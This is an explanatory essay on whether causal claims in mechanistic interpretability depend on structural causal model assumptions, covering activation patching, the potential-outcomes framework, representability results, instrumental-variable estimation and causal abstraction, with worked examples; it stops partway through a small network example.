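# Do causal claims about neural networks need the assumptions of structural causal models?

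## The question and the two ways of modelling causes

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers often describe what they find as an algorithm. They report, for example, that a network adds two numbers, or that one part of it tracks whether a noun is singular. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that these are claims about causes inside the network. Researchers support them with experiments in which they change the network's internal values and observe the output.

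Causal abstraction is the theory that connects those experiments to the algorithm. It treats the network and the algorithm as two causal models of the same process, one detailed and one coarse. Under this theory, the algorithm describes the network if the two respond alike to matching interventions. Researchers usually write both as structural causal models, a formalism from econometrics and computer science with its own assumptions. It is not obvious how many of those assumptions the conclusions need, or whether the conclusions depend mostly on something else.

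An experiment in *Arithmetic in the Wild* illustrates the reasoning. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They gave the model a question about six months after October and stored some of its internal values. Then they gave it a question about two months after April and, partway through the computation, overwrote the matching values with the stored ones. If those values carry only the starting month, the model should answer December, two months after October. At the best point, in layer 18, more than 95 per cent of such swaps gave the predicted answer.

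They also patched between tasks, inserting values from the model's processing of "6+8=" into its processing of a months question. The model then tended to answer February, the second month, since 14 minus 12 is 2. It did so about as often as the unpatched model answers comparable months questions correctly. When they patched from months questions into sums, the model output numbers, such as 14 for six months after August.

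Feucht and colleagues conclude from these results that Llama first adds in ordinary base 10 and only later converts the total into a month. In their causal model, K is the number of the starting month, N is the offset, S = N + K is the sum, and the output is the month that S reaches after wrapping round at twelve. Llama might instead find its answer by moving round a twelve-point dial, since its activations for the months form a circle. Both accounts give the same correct answers, so only an intervention can distinguish them. On a dial, totals of 3 and 15 would both be March, but when the researchers patched activations from questions with those totals into a sum, the model produced different numbers.

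The remaining step is from "the patches came out as this algorithm predicts" to "the network implements this algorithm". *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual convention, under which a network is equivalent to an algorithm if the two behave similarly under interventions. "Implements" is the informal word for this equivalence, so the first claim nearly amounts to the second. But the convention leaves open which interventions count and what justifies calling a group of activations "the starting month".

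### Layers, activations and patches

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic steps. In a language model, software first turns the text into lists of numbers, one for each token (a word or a piece of one), and each layer computes new lists from the previous ones. In the simplest kind of network, a layer works in two steps, which Asiaee (2026) writes in *Causal Mechanism Reduction* as z = Wa + b and a′ = σ(z), apart from some indices. The layer multiplies the incoming numbers a by a table of weights W, adds constants b, and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function σ. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers a and a′, called activations, change with the input. A language model's last layer produces a score for every possible next token.

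A single activation seldom has a meaning that a person can name. Researchers therefore look for features, which are parts of the space of activations that carry one piece of information each. A feature is often a direction that cuts across many neurons. Feucht and colleagues patched features of this kind with the formula

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o),

where h_o is the list of activations in the run under study, h_c is the list from the other run, and the columns of R are the chosen directions, at right angles to each other and of length one. The formula removes whatever h_o has along those directions and puts in what h_c has there.

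For example, suppose two neurons have activations (1, 3) in the current run and (5, 1) in the other run, and the feature is the diagonal direction, measured by the sum of the two activations. The sum is 4 in the current run and 6 in the other. The patch has to raise the sum by 2 without changing anything at right angles to the diagonal, which here is the difference between the activations. It therefore adds 1 to each neuron, giving (2, 4). The sum is now 6, and the difference is still −2. Intervening on this one feature has changed both neurons.

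Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces activations from one run of a network with activations from another. Asiaee (2026) distinguishes two uses of it in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. Some researchers use it to show that a component matters. They run the network on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, copy the component's clean activations into the corrupted run, and measure what share of the clean behaviour returns. Others use it to test whether a simpler model matches the network under intervention. The months experiment is an example of the second use, and its conclusion is more ambitious because it specifies the algorithm as well as its location in the network.

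Feucht and colleagues also needed to find the directions. For the months task, they used a training procedure called distributed alignment search to choose up to eight of the thousands that the model's activations span. The procedure keeps the network frozen and adjusts R until swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts, so it optimizes for the same result that the researchers then measure. The patches between sums and months are stronger evidence, because the searches for the two tasks ran separately and neither was trained on swaps between the tasks.

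### Potential outcomes and structural models

Statisticians and social scientists have two main ways of saying what an intervention would do. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, trace the potential-outcomes framework to Jerzy Neyman's work on randomised experiments in 1923 and to Donald Rubin's extension of it to observational studies in 1974. A potential outcome is the value a variable would take, for a given unit, if certain other variables had given values imposed on them. Their running example is a job-training programme. Let A be 1 if a person enrols and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if the person later has a job. Suppose the population consists of four types of people, in made-up proportions:

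| Unit | Share | A | Y | Y if A is set to 0 | Y if A is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 30% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| u₂ | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| u₃ | 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u₄ | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If everyone enrolled, 60 per cent would have jobs, compared with 10 per cent if nobody did, so the programme's average effect is 50 percentage points. Simply comparing people who enrolled with people who didn't gives 100 points, because everyone who enrolled has a job and nobody else does. In a real study, nobody could fill in both of the last two columns for the same person. This is usually called the fundamental problem of causal inference, the name Wang and colleagues also use.

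A potential-outcomes model, or Rubin causal model, contains only a table like this. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (Ibeling and Icard, 2023) defines it as a set of units, a set of variables, a list of potential outcomes, a function for each potential outcome that assigns a value to every unit, and a probability distribution over the units. The definition also requires that setting a variable to a value gives it that value. The entries don't have to come from any mechanism. The definition permits a row in which an enrolled person has a job but would not have one if somebody set A to 1. Practitioners exclude such rows by separately assuming consistency, a special case of one of the laws that structural models automatically satisfy.

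A structural model begins with the mechanism. It has outside factors, whose values come from beyond the model and follow a probability distribution, and it has variables, each with a function that computes it from other variables and outside factors. The job-training example needs two outside factors. U_A is 1 for people inclined to enrol and 0 for the rest, and U_Y sorts people into those who find work anyway, those who find it only with training, and those who do not find it either way. The functions are:

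- A = U_A
- Y = 1 if U_Y is "anyway", Y = A if U_Y is "with training", and Y = 0 if U_Y is "neither"

An intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant. To enrol everyone, we replace A = U_A with A = 1, keep the function for Y, and solve again. Y is now 1 for everyone except the "neither" group, which is 60 per cent of people if the outside factors have the same joint distribution as the rows of the table. We now derive the potential outcome from the equations instead of writing it down directly. This requires the equations to have exactly one solution for each setting of the outside factors and each intervention, and Ibeling and Icard consider only structural models that meet this condition.

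The procedure also relies on autonomy, the assumption that changing one function leaves the others unchanged. Wang and colleagues argue that this can fail outside the model because a treatment may change a patient's behaviour in ways nobody modelled, or alter how people report the outcome.

Potential outcomes can also be turned into a structural model. In the example, U_Y just names the pair of entries in the last two columns of the table: "anyway" means (1, 1), "with training" means (0, 1), and "neither" means (0, 0). Wang and colleagues describe the general method: the outside factor for a variable is the list of its potential outcomes, and the function looks up the right entry. A structural model built this way has equations but does not explain how training helps anyone.

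We can compare the two frameworks because both yield a counterfactual distribution, which is the joint probability of all the potential outcomes. With the table, we calculate it by adding up the shares of units with the same entries. With the structural model, we solve the equations for every setting of the outside factors and weight each solution by the probability of that setting. The two distributions are the same here, so we can use either to answer the same questions. For example, one third (20 out of 60) of the people who did not enrol and have no job would have had one with training.

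The word "joint" matters because a randomised experiment would reveal the 60 and the 10 per cent, but could not by itself show how the two groups overlap. The share of people who would have a job with training but not without it could be anything from 50 to 60 per cent.

The frameworks still differ in which outcomes they define. A structural model defines the value of every variable under every possible intervention, including what enrolment would have been if somebody had set employment to a given value. A potential-outcomes model can leave such outcomes out, and many who work in that tradition insist on this because they hold that there is no causation without manipulation. Ibeling and Icard therefore compare the two only on the outcomes that the potential-outcomes model includes.

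### A network as a structural model

A trained network easily fits the definition of a structural model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about false discoveries in the field, treats the activations and output as the variables, the network's operations as the functions, and the input as the outside factor. The input is drawn from whatever distribution the researcher wants to explain, such as arithmetic prompts. For a small network with two hidden layers, Asiaee writes H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂), where the input X is the only outside factor. Nothing inside the network is random, so an input and an intervention together determine every activation. Because the computation runs in one direction, the equations always have exactly one solution.

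In the language of potential outcomes, each input is a unit. The same paper on false discoveries contains an example small enough to write out in full. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B both copy it, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1. With p as the probability that X is 1, part of the response table reads:

| Input | Probability | Y | Y if A is set to 0 | Y if A is set to 1 | Y if A and B are both set to 0 |
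|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 1 − p | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X = 1 | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 is a form of patching, because 1 is the value A takes on the other input. Judged only by its inputs and outputs, this network copies its input. The interventions show that there are two routes from input to output and that either is enough. When the input is 1, the output changes if both nodes are silenced but not if only A is.

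Every row of this table is complete. The fundamental problem of causal inference arises because a person either enrols or does not, so only one outcome can be observed, but a researcher can run a network on the same input as often as needed and intervene differently each time. Autonomy is also guaranteed here, because the researcher's software overwrites one value and computes everything downstream with the original functions.

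Researchers cannot in practice try every prompt with every intervention, so they sample, and a reported success rate is an average over the inputs and interventions they chose to sample from. About 4,600 random runs are enough to estimate such a rate to within two percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, according to a standard bound that Asiaee uses. Asiaee also stresses that the choice of interventions is part of the claim, because a simplified model that matches the network when a tenth of its variables are swapped at a time may not match when half are.

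Describing a network with a causal model does not imply that the network itself models causes in the world. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which uses the phrase "the compute graph is the causal graph", explicitly does not claim that networks form causal models of their training data or learn to reason about causes. Asiaee adds the same caveat in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*. A structural model of Llama describes what would happen to Llama's output if somebody changed an activation, and that description would be just as accurate if Llama represented August as coming after December.

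### Four kinds of assumption

So calling a network a structural model is fairly uncontroversial. The disputes are about the coarser model and its relation to the network, and they tend to conflate four kinds of assumption. Structural laws (composition and reversibility) relate potential outcomes to one another and hold in every structural model with unique solutions. A missing arrow means that one variable has no effect on another when the second variable's direct causes are held fixed. In the months algorithm, for example, the offset influences the answer only through the sum. An independence assumption means that the potential outcomes of two variables are statistically independent across units. This fails in the job-training example because the people inclined to enrol are also better placed to find work. A limit on the alignment map restricts how a researcher may re-describe activations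 before matching parts of them to the algorithm's variables. It might allow only rotations, for instance, such as the one that turns two neurons into a sum and a difference.

Every structural model includes the laws, but the arrows and independences are further claims that only some structural models satisfy. Wang and colleagues note that some authors apply "structural causal model" to any system of such equations, while others reserve it for systems whose outside factors are independent. Ibeling and Icard use the wider sense. Because the term is used in both senses, a critic who rejects independence may seem to be rejecting structural models altogether.

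The alignment map translates between the two models. It belongs to neither, and the network's equations do not determine it. *Position* (2026), an audit of the assumptions behind interpretability papers, includes assumptions about causal structure and about the map, but does not separate them in this way. For activation patching, it lists the assumption that the chosen components account for all causal pathways, which is a claim about which arrows are absent from the causal graph. For causal abstraction, it lists the assumption that the correspondence between activations and the high-level model survives intervention, which is a claim about the map.

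The structural model of Llama in the months experiment is exact and includes every weight, but it has no variable for the starting month. Feucht and colleagues introduced that variable when they chose to look for it in a flat subspace of at most eight dimensions. Sutter and colleagues treat the choice of permitted maps between network and algorithm as an assumption about how networks encode information. This assumption matters because, with no limit on the map, any network can match any algorithm.

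## When potential outcomes can be represented by a structural model

We can write any structural model with unique solutions as a table of potential outcomes, but the potential-outcomes framework also allows tables that no set of equations could produce. Ibeling and Icard determine exactly which tables equations can produce. Their condition uses three rules, and when one of them fails, a standard method for analysing imperfect experiments can give wrong answers.

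The rules are easiest to state in symbols. For a given unit, Y(w) is the value of Y under an intervention w, and plain Y is its value with no intervention. Y(w, z) is its value under both w and an intervention that sets the variable Z to z.

### The three laws

Effectiveness means that interventions succeed:

Y(w, y) = y.

Overwriting an activation in a network satisfies effectiveness, the law that a variable set to a value takes that value, but an intervention in a drug trial may not. Suppose A records whether a patient takes the drug, and researchers try to set A to 1 by handing out pills. If the patient never swallows them, A stays at 0. Ibeling and Icard observe that researchers respond to such cases by choosing better variables rather than giving up the law. The researchers separate the assignment to treatment from the treatment the patient actually takes, and effectiveness then holds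 for the assignment.

Composition covers interventions that impose what would have happened anyway:

if Y(w) = y and Z(w) = z, then Z(w, y) = z.

Composition requires that if Y takes the value y under the intervention w, then also setting Y to y does not change Z. In the small network, nodes A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Suppose the input is 1 and we set A to 0. B still copies the input, so B and the output are both 1. Setting B to 1 as well leaves the output at 1. A table with an output of 0 for this double intervention would violate composition, because setting B to 1 only gives it the value it already had.

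When w is empty, composition reduces to the consistency assumption, which states that if Y = y and Z = z, then Z(y) = z. A person who enrols in a job programme and finds a job satisfies it if she would also have a job after somebody set her enrolment to 1. Weinberger (2022), in *Comparing Rubin and Pearl's causal modelling frameworks*, describes how the assumption might fail, since people forced into a programme may resent it and gain nothing. Someone who enrols willingly and finds work, but would not have found work if forced to enrol, has A = 1 and Y = 1 but Y(A=1) = 0.

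Reversibility deals with variables that may influence each other:

if Y(w, z) = y and Z(w, y) = z, then Y(w) = y.

If setting Z to z would make Y equal y, and setting Y to y would make Z equal z, then Y equals y when we set neither of them. Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* gives the equations X = Y and Y = −X, where both variables can be −1, 0 or 1. These equations contain feedback but always have exactly one solution, and they obey this law. Setting X to 1 makes Y equal −1, but setting Y to −1 makes X equal −1, so X = 1 and Y = −1 do not produce each other. The only values that do are X = 0 and Y = 0, which are the solution.

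Suppose two friends each go to a party exactly when the other goes, and both are at home tonight. If someone made either one go, the other would go too. Reversibility would then require both to be at the party already. Their table of potential outcomes therefore violates reversibility, though it satisfies composition. The matching equations, X = Y and Y = X, have two solutions, one with both friends at the party and one with both at home. Halpern suggests treating multiple solutions as different equilibria, as with supply and demand or populations of rabbits and wolves. A table like this can therefore be a sensible description even though no structural model with unique solutions fits it.

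The two variables in the law have to be different. Halpern's first statement of the law omitted this condition, and *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011) later noted that it is necessary. Without it, the law would require Y to equal both 0 and 1 when nobody intervenes, because setting Y to 0 gives 0 and setting Y to 1 gives 1.

*Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) points out that reversibility follows from the other rules when there is no feedback. Without feedback, at least one of Y and Z has no influence on the other. If Z has no influence on Y, then Y(w) is the same as Y(w, z), which is y. If Y has no influence on Z, then Z(w) is the same as Z(w, y), which is z, so by composition Y(w) equals Y(w, z), which is y.

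This covers the neural networks that interpretability researchers usually patch, since their computation runs in one direction. These networks also obey composition. If the two runs in the months experiment have the same values along the chosen directions, the patching formula adds zero and nothing downstream changes. The laws therefore certainly hold for the network itself. If patching a run's activations back into the same run changes the output, there is probably a mistake in the code.

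The laws are less settled in the social sciences. Ibeling and Icard find that writers in the potential-outcomes tradition have sometimes stated instances of composition and sometimes used it in derivations without saying so. Reversibility does not seem to have come up in that tradition.

### Full tables and missing columns

Ibeling and Icard show that a potential-outcomes model is representable by a structural model exactly when it extends to a full model that satisfies composition and reversibility. They assume effectiveness throughout. To extend a model, we keep its units, variables and all existing entries, and add columns for further potential outcomes. A full model lists the value of every variable under every possible intervention.

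The job-training table with four types of people is not full, because it has no columns for what enrolment would have been if we had set employment to 0 or 1. Effectiveness determines any other missing entries. We can fill the two missing columns with each person's actual enrolment, assuming that a later job cannot change an earlier decision to enrol. The completed table satisfies both laws, so the original table is representable.

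One half of the proof starts from a structural model that represents the table. For each unit, we find a setting of the outside factors that reproduces the unit's entries, then use the equations to calculate the missing entries. The resulting full table obeys the laws because every structural model with unique solutions does.

The other half starts from a full table that obeys the laws and constructs equations for it. Ibeling and Icard take this half from a theorem of Halpern's, which uses the same look-up trick that turns potential outcomes into outside factors. For each variable, we define a function that looks up the unit's entry for that variable when we set all the others. The table's own entries solve these equations because, by composition, imposing the values that the other variables already take under an intervention leaves the remaining variable unchanged. There is no second solution,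 since reversibility implies that any values that produce one another must be the ones already in the table.

Reversibility can hold without uniqueness. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* proves that reversibility also holds in a class of models without feedback whose laws leave some outcomes to chance, and these models normally have many solutions. In Halpern's setting, reversibility excludes extra solutions because each function returns a single value.

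A table can also satisfy the laws everywhere and still not be representable by a structural model, because the laws only constrain the entries it contains. There may be no way to fill in the missing columns without breaking a law, just as a half-finished sudoku can have no mistakes and still have no solution. Ibeling and Icard take their example from one of the best-known results in the potential-outcomes literature.

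### The effect among compliers

Suppose the training programme offers places by lottery. Some winners turn the offer down, and some losers enrol by another route. Let Z be 1 for people with an offer, A be 1 for people who enrol, and Y be 1 for people who later have a job. Comparing people who enrol with people who don't is misleading, because people chose whether to enrol. A comparison of lottery winners with losers avoids this problem, but it measures the effect of the offer rather than the effect of the training.

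In 1994 Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist showed how to recover the effect of the training for one group, the compliers, who enrol if they have an offer and do not enrol otherwise. Their quantity, the local average treatment effect or LATE, is the average of Y(A=1) − Y(A=0) among people with A(Z=1) = 1 and A(Z=0) = 0. We can't pick these people out individually, since nobody sees what a lottery winner would have done after losing. But the formula needs only two averages:

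LATE = (effect of the offer on employment) ÷ (effect of the offer on enrolment).

If offers raise employment by 20 percentage points and enrolment by 40, for instance, training raises employment among compliers by 50 points.

The usual justification has two assumptions. Monotonicity means that nobody does the opposite of what the lottery suggests, enrolling without an offer but refusing with one. The exclusion restriction means that the offer has no effect on employment once we fix whether the person enrols:

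Y(Z=0, A=a) = Y(Z=1, A=a).

A causal graph expresses such a restriction by omitting the arrow from Z to Y.

Ibeling and Icard show that these assumptions are not sufficient. Put in terms of the training programme, their example is a population with four types of people, where ε can be any number from 0 to 1/4:

| Type | Share | A(Z=1) | A(Z=0) | Y(Z=z, A=1) | Y(Z=z, A=0) | Y(A=1) | Y(A=0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
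| u₀ | 3/4 − ε | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u₁ | 1/4 − ε | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| u₂ | ε | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u₃ | ε | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The entries in the columns with Z=z are the same whether z is 0 or 1, so the exclusion restriction holds. Everybody is a complier, so monotonicity holds too.

The offer changes everyone's enrolment, so the denominator of the formula is 1. The numerator is the change in employment when we set both the offer and enrolment to 1 instead of 0. People of type u₀ gain a job, those of type u₁ lose one, and the rest see no change, so the numerator is (3/4 − ε) − (1/4 − ε) = 1/2, and the formula gives 1/2 for every ε. The actual effect among compliers comes from the last two columns, where people of type u₂ also gain a job, so it is (3/4 − ε) − (1/4 − ε) + ε = 1/2 + ε. If ε is 0.1, the formula gives 50 percentage points when the actual effect is 60.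 At the largest ε, the actual effect is 75.

More data from the lottery would not reveal the error. As ε grows, types u₂ and u₃ replace equal numbers of u₀ and u₁. When the offer and enrolment are both set, 3/4 of people in training and 1/4 of people not in training have jobs, whatever the value of ε. Ibeling and Icard write that every experimentally testable quantity agrees across the family. This must refer to experiments that control the offer. If somebody could set enrolment to 1 and leave the offer alone, 3/4 + ε of the population would have jobs, and the experiment would reveal ε.

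People of type u₂ cause the problem. They have a job if somebody sets only their enrolment to 1, but not if somebody also sets their offer to either value. Suppose we add the missing column Z(A=1), which records whether they have an offer when only enrolment is set to 1. If we enter 1 for u₂, composition requires Y to stay at 1 when Z is also set to 1, but the table has 0. If we enter 0, the same contradiction arises with Z set to 0. So no full extension obeys composition, and the model is unrepresentable unless ε is 0. The original table violates no law only because it has no column for Z(A=1).

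The principle that excludes u₂ is one that Ibeling and Icard name outcome decomposition:

Y(A=a) = Y(Z=1, A=a).

Angrist, Imbens and Donald Rubin introduced outcome decomposition in 1996 as a matter of notation. It doesn't follow from the exclusion restriction, under which the offer makes no difference once enrolment is fixed. The exclusion restriction compares two interventions that both set the offer, while outcome decomposition compares an intervention that sets the offer with one that doesn't.

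Composition supplies the missing step. For a person with Y(A=a) = y, Z is either 1 or 0 under the intervention A=a. If Z is 1, composition gives Y(Z=1, A=a) = y. If Z is 0, composition gives Y(Z=0, A=a) = y, and the exclusion restriction then gives Y(Z=1, A=a) = y. In both cases, Y(A=a) = Y(Z=1, A=a).

This argument requires Z(A=a) to have a value, but any value will do. A researcher who believes there is no causation without manipulation may refuse to include that outcome in the table. Outcome decomposition is then a separate assumption, and the researcher needs another reason to accept it.

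Once we have outcome decomposition, the formula follows. The exclusion restriction implies that the offer has no effect on employment for people who would enrol regardless of it or people who would never enrol. Monotonicity rules out people who would enrol only without the offer. For each complier, the offer's effect is Y(Z=1, A=1) − Y(Z=0, A=0), which equals Y(A=1) − Y(A=0) by outcome decomposition and the exclusion restriction. The offer's average effect on employment is therefore the average effect of enrolment among compliers multiplied by their share of the population, which is the denominator of the formula.

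Composition also justifies calculating the numerator by comparing the employment of winners and losers, as real studies do. The numerator refers to a double intervention, which sets the offer and then sets enrolment to the value it would have taken under that offer. Ibeling and Icard prove that the two comparisons agree in every representable model, because imposing the enrolment that would have occurred anyway changes nothing.

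They conclude that much of this literature can naturally be read as tacitly assuming something like representability, although the derivation does not need composition in full. How researchers write the exclusion restriction fits this reading. For example, Wang and colleagues state it as Y(z, a) = Y(a), which already includes outcome decomposition. They derive it from structural equations in which Z does not appear in the equation for Y, and in that setting the stronger and weaker forms are equivalent.

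### Whether the two frameworks are equivalent

Judea Pearl wrote of structural causal models and potential outcomes that "a theorem in one is a theorem in the other". Ibeling and Icard prove that the rules of probability, together with effectiveness, composition and reversibility, are enough to derive every statement about counterfactual probabilities that holds in all structural models with unique solutions. For potential-outcomes models in general, they prove that probability and effectiveness are enough to derive every such statement that holds in all of them. The step from the exclusion restriction to outcome decomposition is therefore a theorem for structural models but not for potential-outcomes models in general. Pearl's claim is correct for full models that satisfy composition and reversibility, and Ibeling and Icard suggest that this is the best way to understand it.

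Markus (2021), in *Causal effects and counterfactual conditionals*, objects to how Pearl argues for the claim. Pearl uses Rubin's notation to write counterfactuals that a structural model defines. According to a summary on a website of the CUNY Graduate Center, this shows only that two ways of writing Pearl's theory are equivalent, not that Pearl's and Rubin's theories make the same claims about their subject. Markus accepts this weak equivalence but denies strong equivalence, which would mean that the frameworks express the same thing in different ways. The table with type u₂ illustrates the worry, because such a table never comes up if we always read Y(A=1) off a structural model, where composition holds automatically.

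Weinberger replies that Markus compares models one pair at a time, when he should ask whether each framework has some model for any given scenario. One of Markus's cases concerns hidden common causes. A structural model without a two-headed arc between two variables rules out an unmeasured cause of both, whereas the corresponding potential-outcomes model can allow for one without asserting it. Weinberger answers that we can use a different structural model, one with the arc, but admits a drawback, which is that modellers then use the same mark for a common cause they believe in and for one they merely cannot exclude.

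Markus also argues that structural counterfactuals always hold relative to a model, so anyone who adopts a false model of a person has to accept false counterfactuals about that person. Weinberger responds that a correct structural model of the same person also exists. Weinberger seems right about what the framework can express, but this response is little help to a researcher who doesn't know which model is correct.

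A harder case for Weinberger involves two variables that are distinct but necessarily equal. In a structural model with the equation X = Z, somebody can replace the equation and give X and Z different values. Markus reads Rubin as allowing variables that nobody can make differ in this way. Weinberger grants that only the potential-outcomes framework seems able to represent this case, but doubts that it matters. X and Z may be two names for one quantity, listed separately for convenience, or they may have a non-causal connection, which a causal model need not explain.

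Reversibility shows that the exception is genuine, at least if we can set either variable and the other always takes the same value. The values 0 and 0 then produce each other, and so do 1 and 1, as with the two friends and the party, which means no structural model with unique solutions fits. Markus is therefore right that some potential-outcomes models have no structural counterpart, and Weinberger's reply is best read as an argument that we don't need those models.

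Weinberger's test case is a long-running argument about consistency, which is a theorem in Pearl's framework. If participants would resent a compulsory programme and gain nothing from it, Pearl holds that we should not accept a model in which the programme helps them. Tyler VanderWeele, who works with potential outcomes, proposed in 2009 that researchers instead treat consistency as an empirical assumption and judge it case by case. Researchers who study a voluntary programme may have no opinion about what compulsion would do. Pearl's approach requires them to form one, but it gives them a model that applies to more situations. Weinberger regards this as a disagreement about method, in which the two sides make different trade-offs between how general a model is and how much researchers must commit to.

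Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, develop a theory of counterfactual probability that does not start from causal models. They assign probabilities jointly to events in several possible worlds and do not regard interventions as necessary to a theory of counterfactuals.

Wang and colleagues use a different method to reach a result close to Ibeling and Icard's. They start with each variable's potential outcomes under interventions that set all of its direct causes, then derive every other potential outcome by substitution, working forward from causes to effects. If interventions on every variable are well defined, the resulting potential-outcomes model is equivalent to a structural model. This condition takes the place of fullness, and the substitution ensures that composition holds.

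The equivalence does not extend to structural models with independent outside factors, because these assume far more. Wang and colleagues measure the difference in an example with three yes-or-no variables, where a background characteristic L, such as prior education, influences enrolment A and employment Y. The joint distribution of L, the two potential outcomes of A and the four of Y has 127 free parameters. Assuming that L accounts for all confounding between enrolment and employment is enough to estimate the average effect of training, and leaves 123 free parameters. Assuming that the outside factors are independent leaves only 19. Most of the 104 additional constraints cannot be tested even in a randomised experiment, because they relate what a person would do with the education to what would happen to the same person without it.

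## What it means for an algorithm to abstract a network

So far we have compared models that share their variables, but a network and an algorithm don't. The months algorithm has four variables, while Llama has thousands of activations in every layer. To say that the algorithm describes the network, we need a rule that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a second rule that translates interventions.

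### Exact transformation

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, proposed the condition that most later definitions build on. They motivate it with a case where translation fails. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but raising it through diet seemed to increase the disease in some experiments and reduce it in others. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is thought to be harmful, and HDL, which is thought to be protective. Suppose a patient has 130 units of LDL and 50 of HDL. A diet that adds 20 units of LDL and one that adds 20 units of HDL both bring the total to 200, but they have opposite effects on the heart, so "set total cholesterol to 200" has no definite effect.

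Let L be the detailed model, with variables X, and let H be the coarse model, with variables Y. A function τ translates each state of L, meaning a value for every variable, into a state of H. A second function ω translates each permitted intervention on L into an intervention on H. H is an exact transformation of L if every permitted intervention i satisfies

P(τ(X) | do(i)) = P(Y | do(ω(i))),

where do(i) means that somebody has carried out i. We can intervene on the detailed model and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the coarse model. Both routes must lead to the same distribution. In the cholesterol case, ω sends both diets to "total = 200". The left-hand side differs between the diets, so the right-hand side can't match both.

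The definition also restricts ω. Every intervention on H must have at least one counterpart in L, so that a claim about total cholesterol always refers to something a person could do to LDL and HDL. And ω must preserve order, meaning that if one intervention does everything another does and more, the same must hold for their translations.

A model can restrict which interventions are permitted. Rubenstein and colleagues describe a room with a window and two light bulbs, where we can take out the bulbs but have no switch and no curtains. Their model of the room has only four interventions: remove neither bulb, the first, the second, or both. A translation that fails for one list of interventions can hold for a shorter one. If researchers considered only diets that hold HDL at 50, any two diets with the same total cholesterol would have the same effect, and the conflict would disappear.

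This original definition already uses "structural model" in its wider sense. It requires the equations to have a unique solution under every permitted intervention, but it allows feedback and does not assume the outside factors are independent.

For neural networks, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, drop the probabilities and write

τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i)).

In this equation, L_i is the network after the intervention i, and Solve returns the values of all the variables. Giving the network an input also counts as an intervention here, because it sets the input variables, so the equation has to hold for each input separately.

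### Constructive abstraction

Exact transformation allows τ to mix the low-level variables in any way. In 2019 Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern proposed a series of definitions that the short survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) describes as progressively more restrictive. Constructive abstraction, the definition interpretability researchers use most, comes from this line of work.

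In a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable V has its own group of low-level variables, and the groups don't overlap. Any low-level variables left over go into a discard group. A function π_V maps the values in V's group to a value of V. Applying each of these functions to its own group translates a whole low-level state into a high-level one, which gives τ. The functions also give ω, which maps a low-level intervention to a high-level one if the states compatible with the first translate into exactly the states compatible with the second. An intervention that sets only part of a group usually has no counterpart in the algorithm. H is a constructive abstraction of L if it is an exact transformation of L under this τ and ω.

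Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that three operations produce every translation of this kind:

- Marginalisation drops some variables and connects their causes directly to their effects.
- Variable merge turns each group into a single variable, whose value is the list of the group's values.
- Value merge treats several values of a variable as one.

A standard philosophical example of the last operation, value merge, is a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. It pecks at both crimson and scarlet, so a model of its pecking can merge the two shades. Total cholesterol is an unsuccessful value merge. We can combine LDL and HDL into a single variable whose values are pairs of numbers, but merging all pairs with the same sum groups together pairs that have different effects. We can always carry out the three operations, but the result may not be an abstraction.

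### A network that compares two pairs

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The task is to judge whether the relation within one pair of objects is the same as the relation within another. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Psychologists have used versions of this task to study abstract thinking in infants, chimpanzees and other animals.

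The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if x₁ = x₂, and B₂ is 1 if x₃ = x₄. The answer C is 1 if B₁ = B₂. The network has two hidden layers of four units each and uses the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)
- k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), k₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)
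- y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

The network's answer is yes if y is 0 and no if y is positive. Write a for h₁ + h₂, which is the distance between x₁ and x₂, and b for h₃ + h₄, the distance between x₃ and x₄. Then y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)). When every input is 0 or 1, there are only four cases:

| First pair | Second pair | a | b | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
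| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | No |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

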